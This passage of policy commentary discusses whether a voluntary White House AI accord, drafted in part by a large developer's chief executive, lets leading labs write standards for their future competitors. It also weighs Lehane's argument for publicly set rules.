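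Voluntary agreements don't stop anyone from entering the market, so the moat objection hardly applies to the White House accord. But the chief executive of one of the largest developers drafted it, and the signatories will write the standards that follow. They could settle on whatever they already do, which would make the accord easy to keep without raising the lowered baseline. Lehane argues that a public framework would reduce the concentration of power, because elected officials would set the standards that laboratories now set for themselves. The argument is persuasive if legislators get independent advice on what the standards should contain. If they copy the companies' own frameworks into law, as they have partly done so far, the largest developers will have written the rules for their future competitors.
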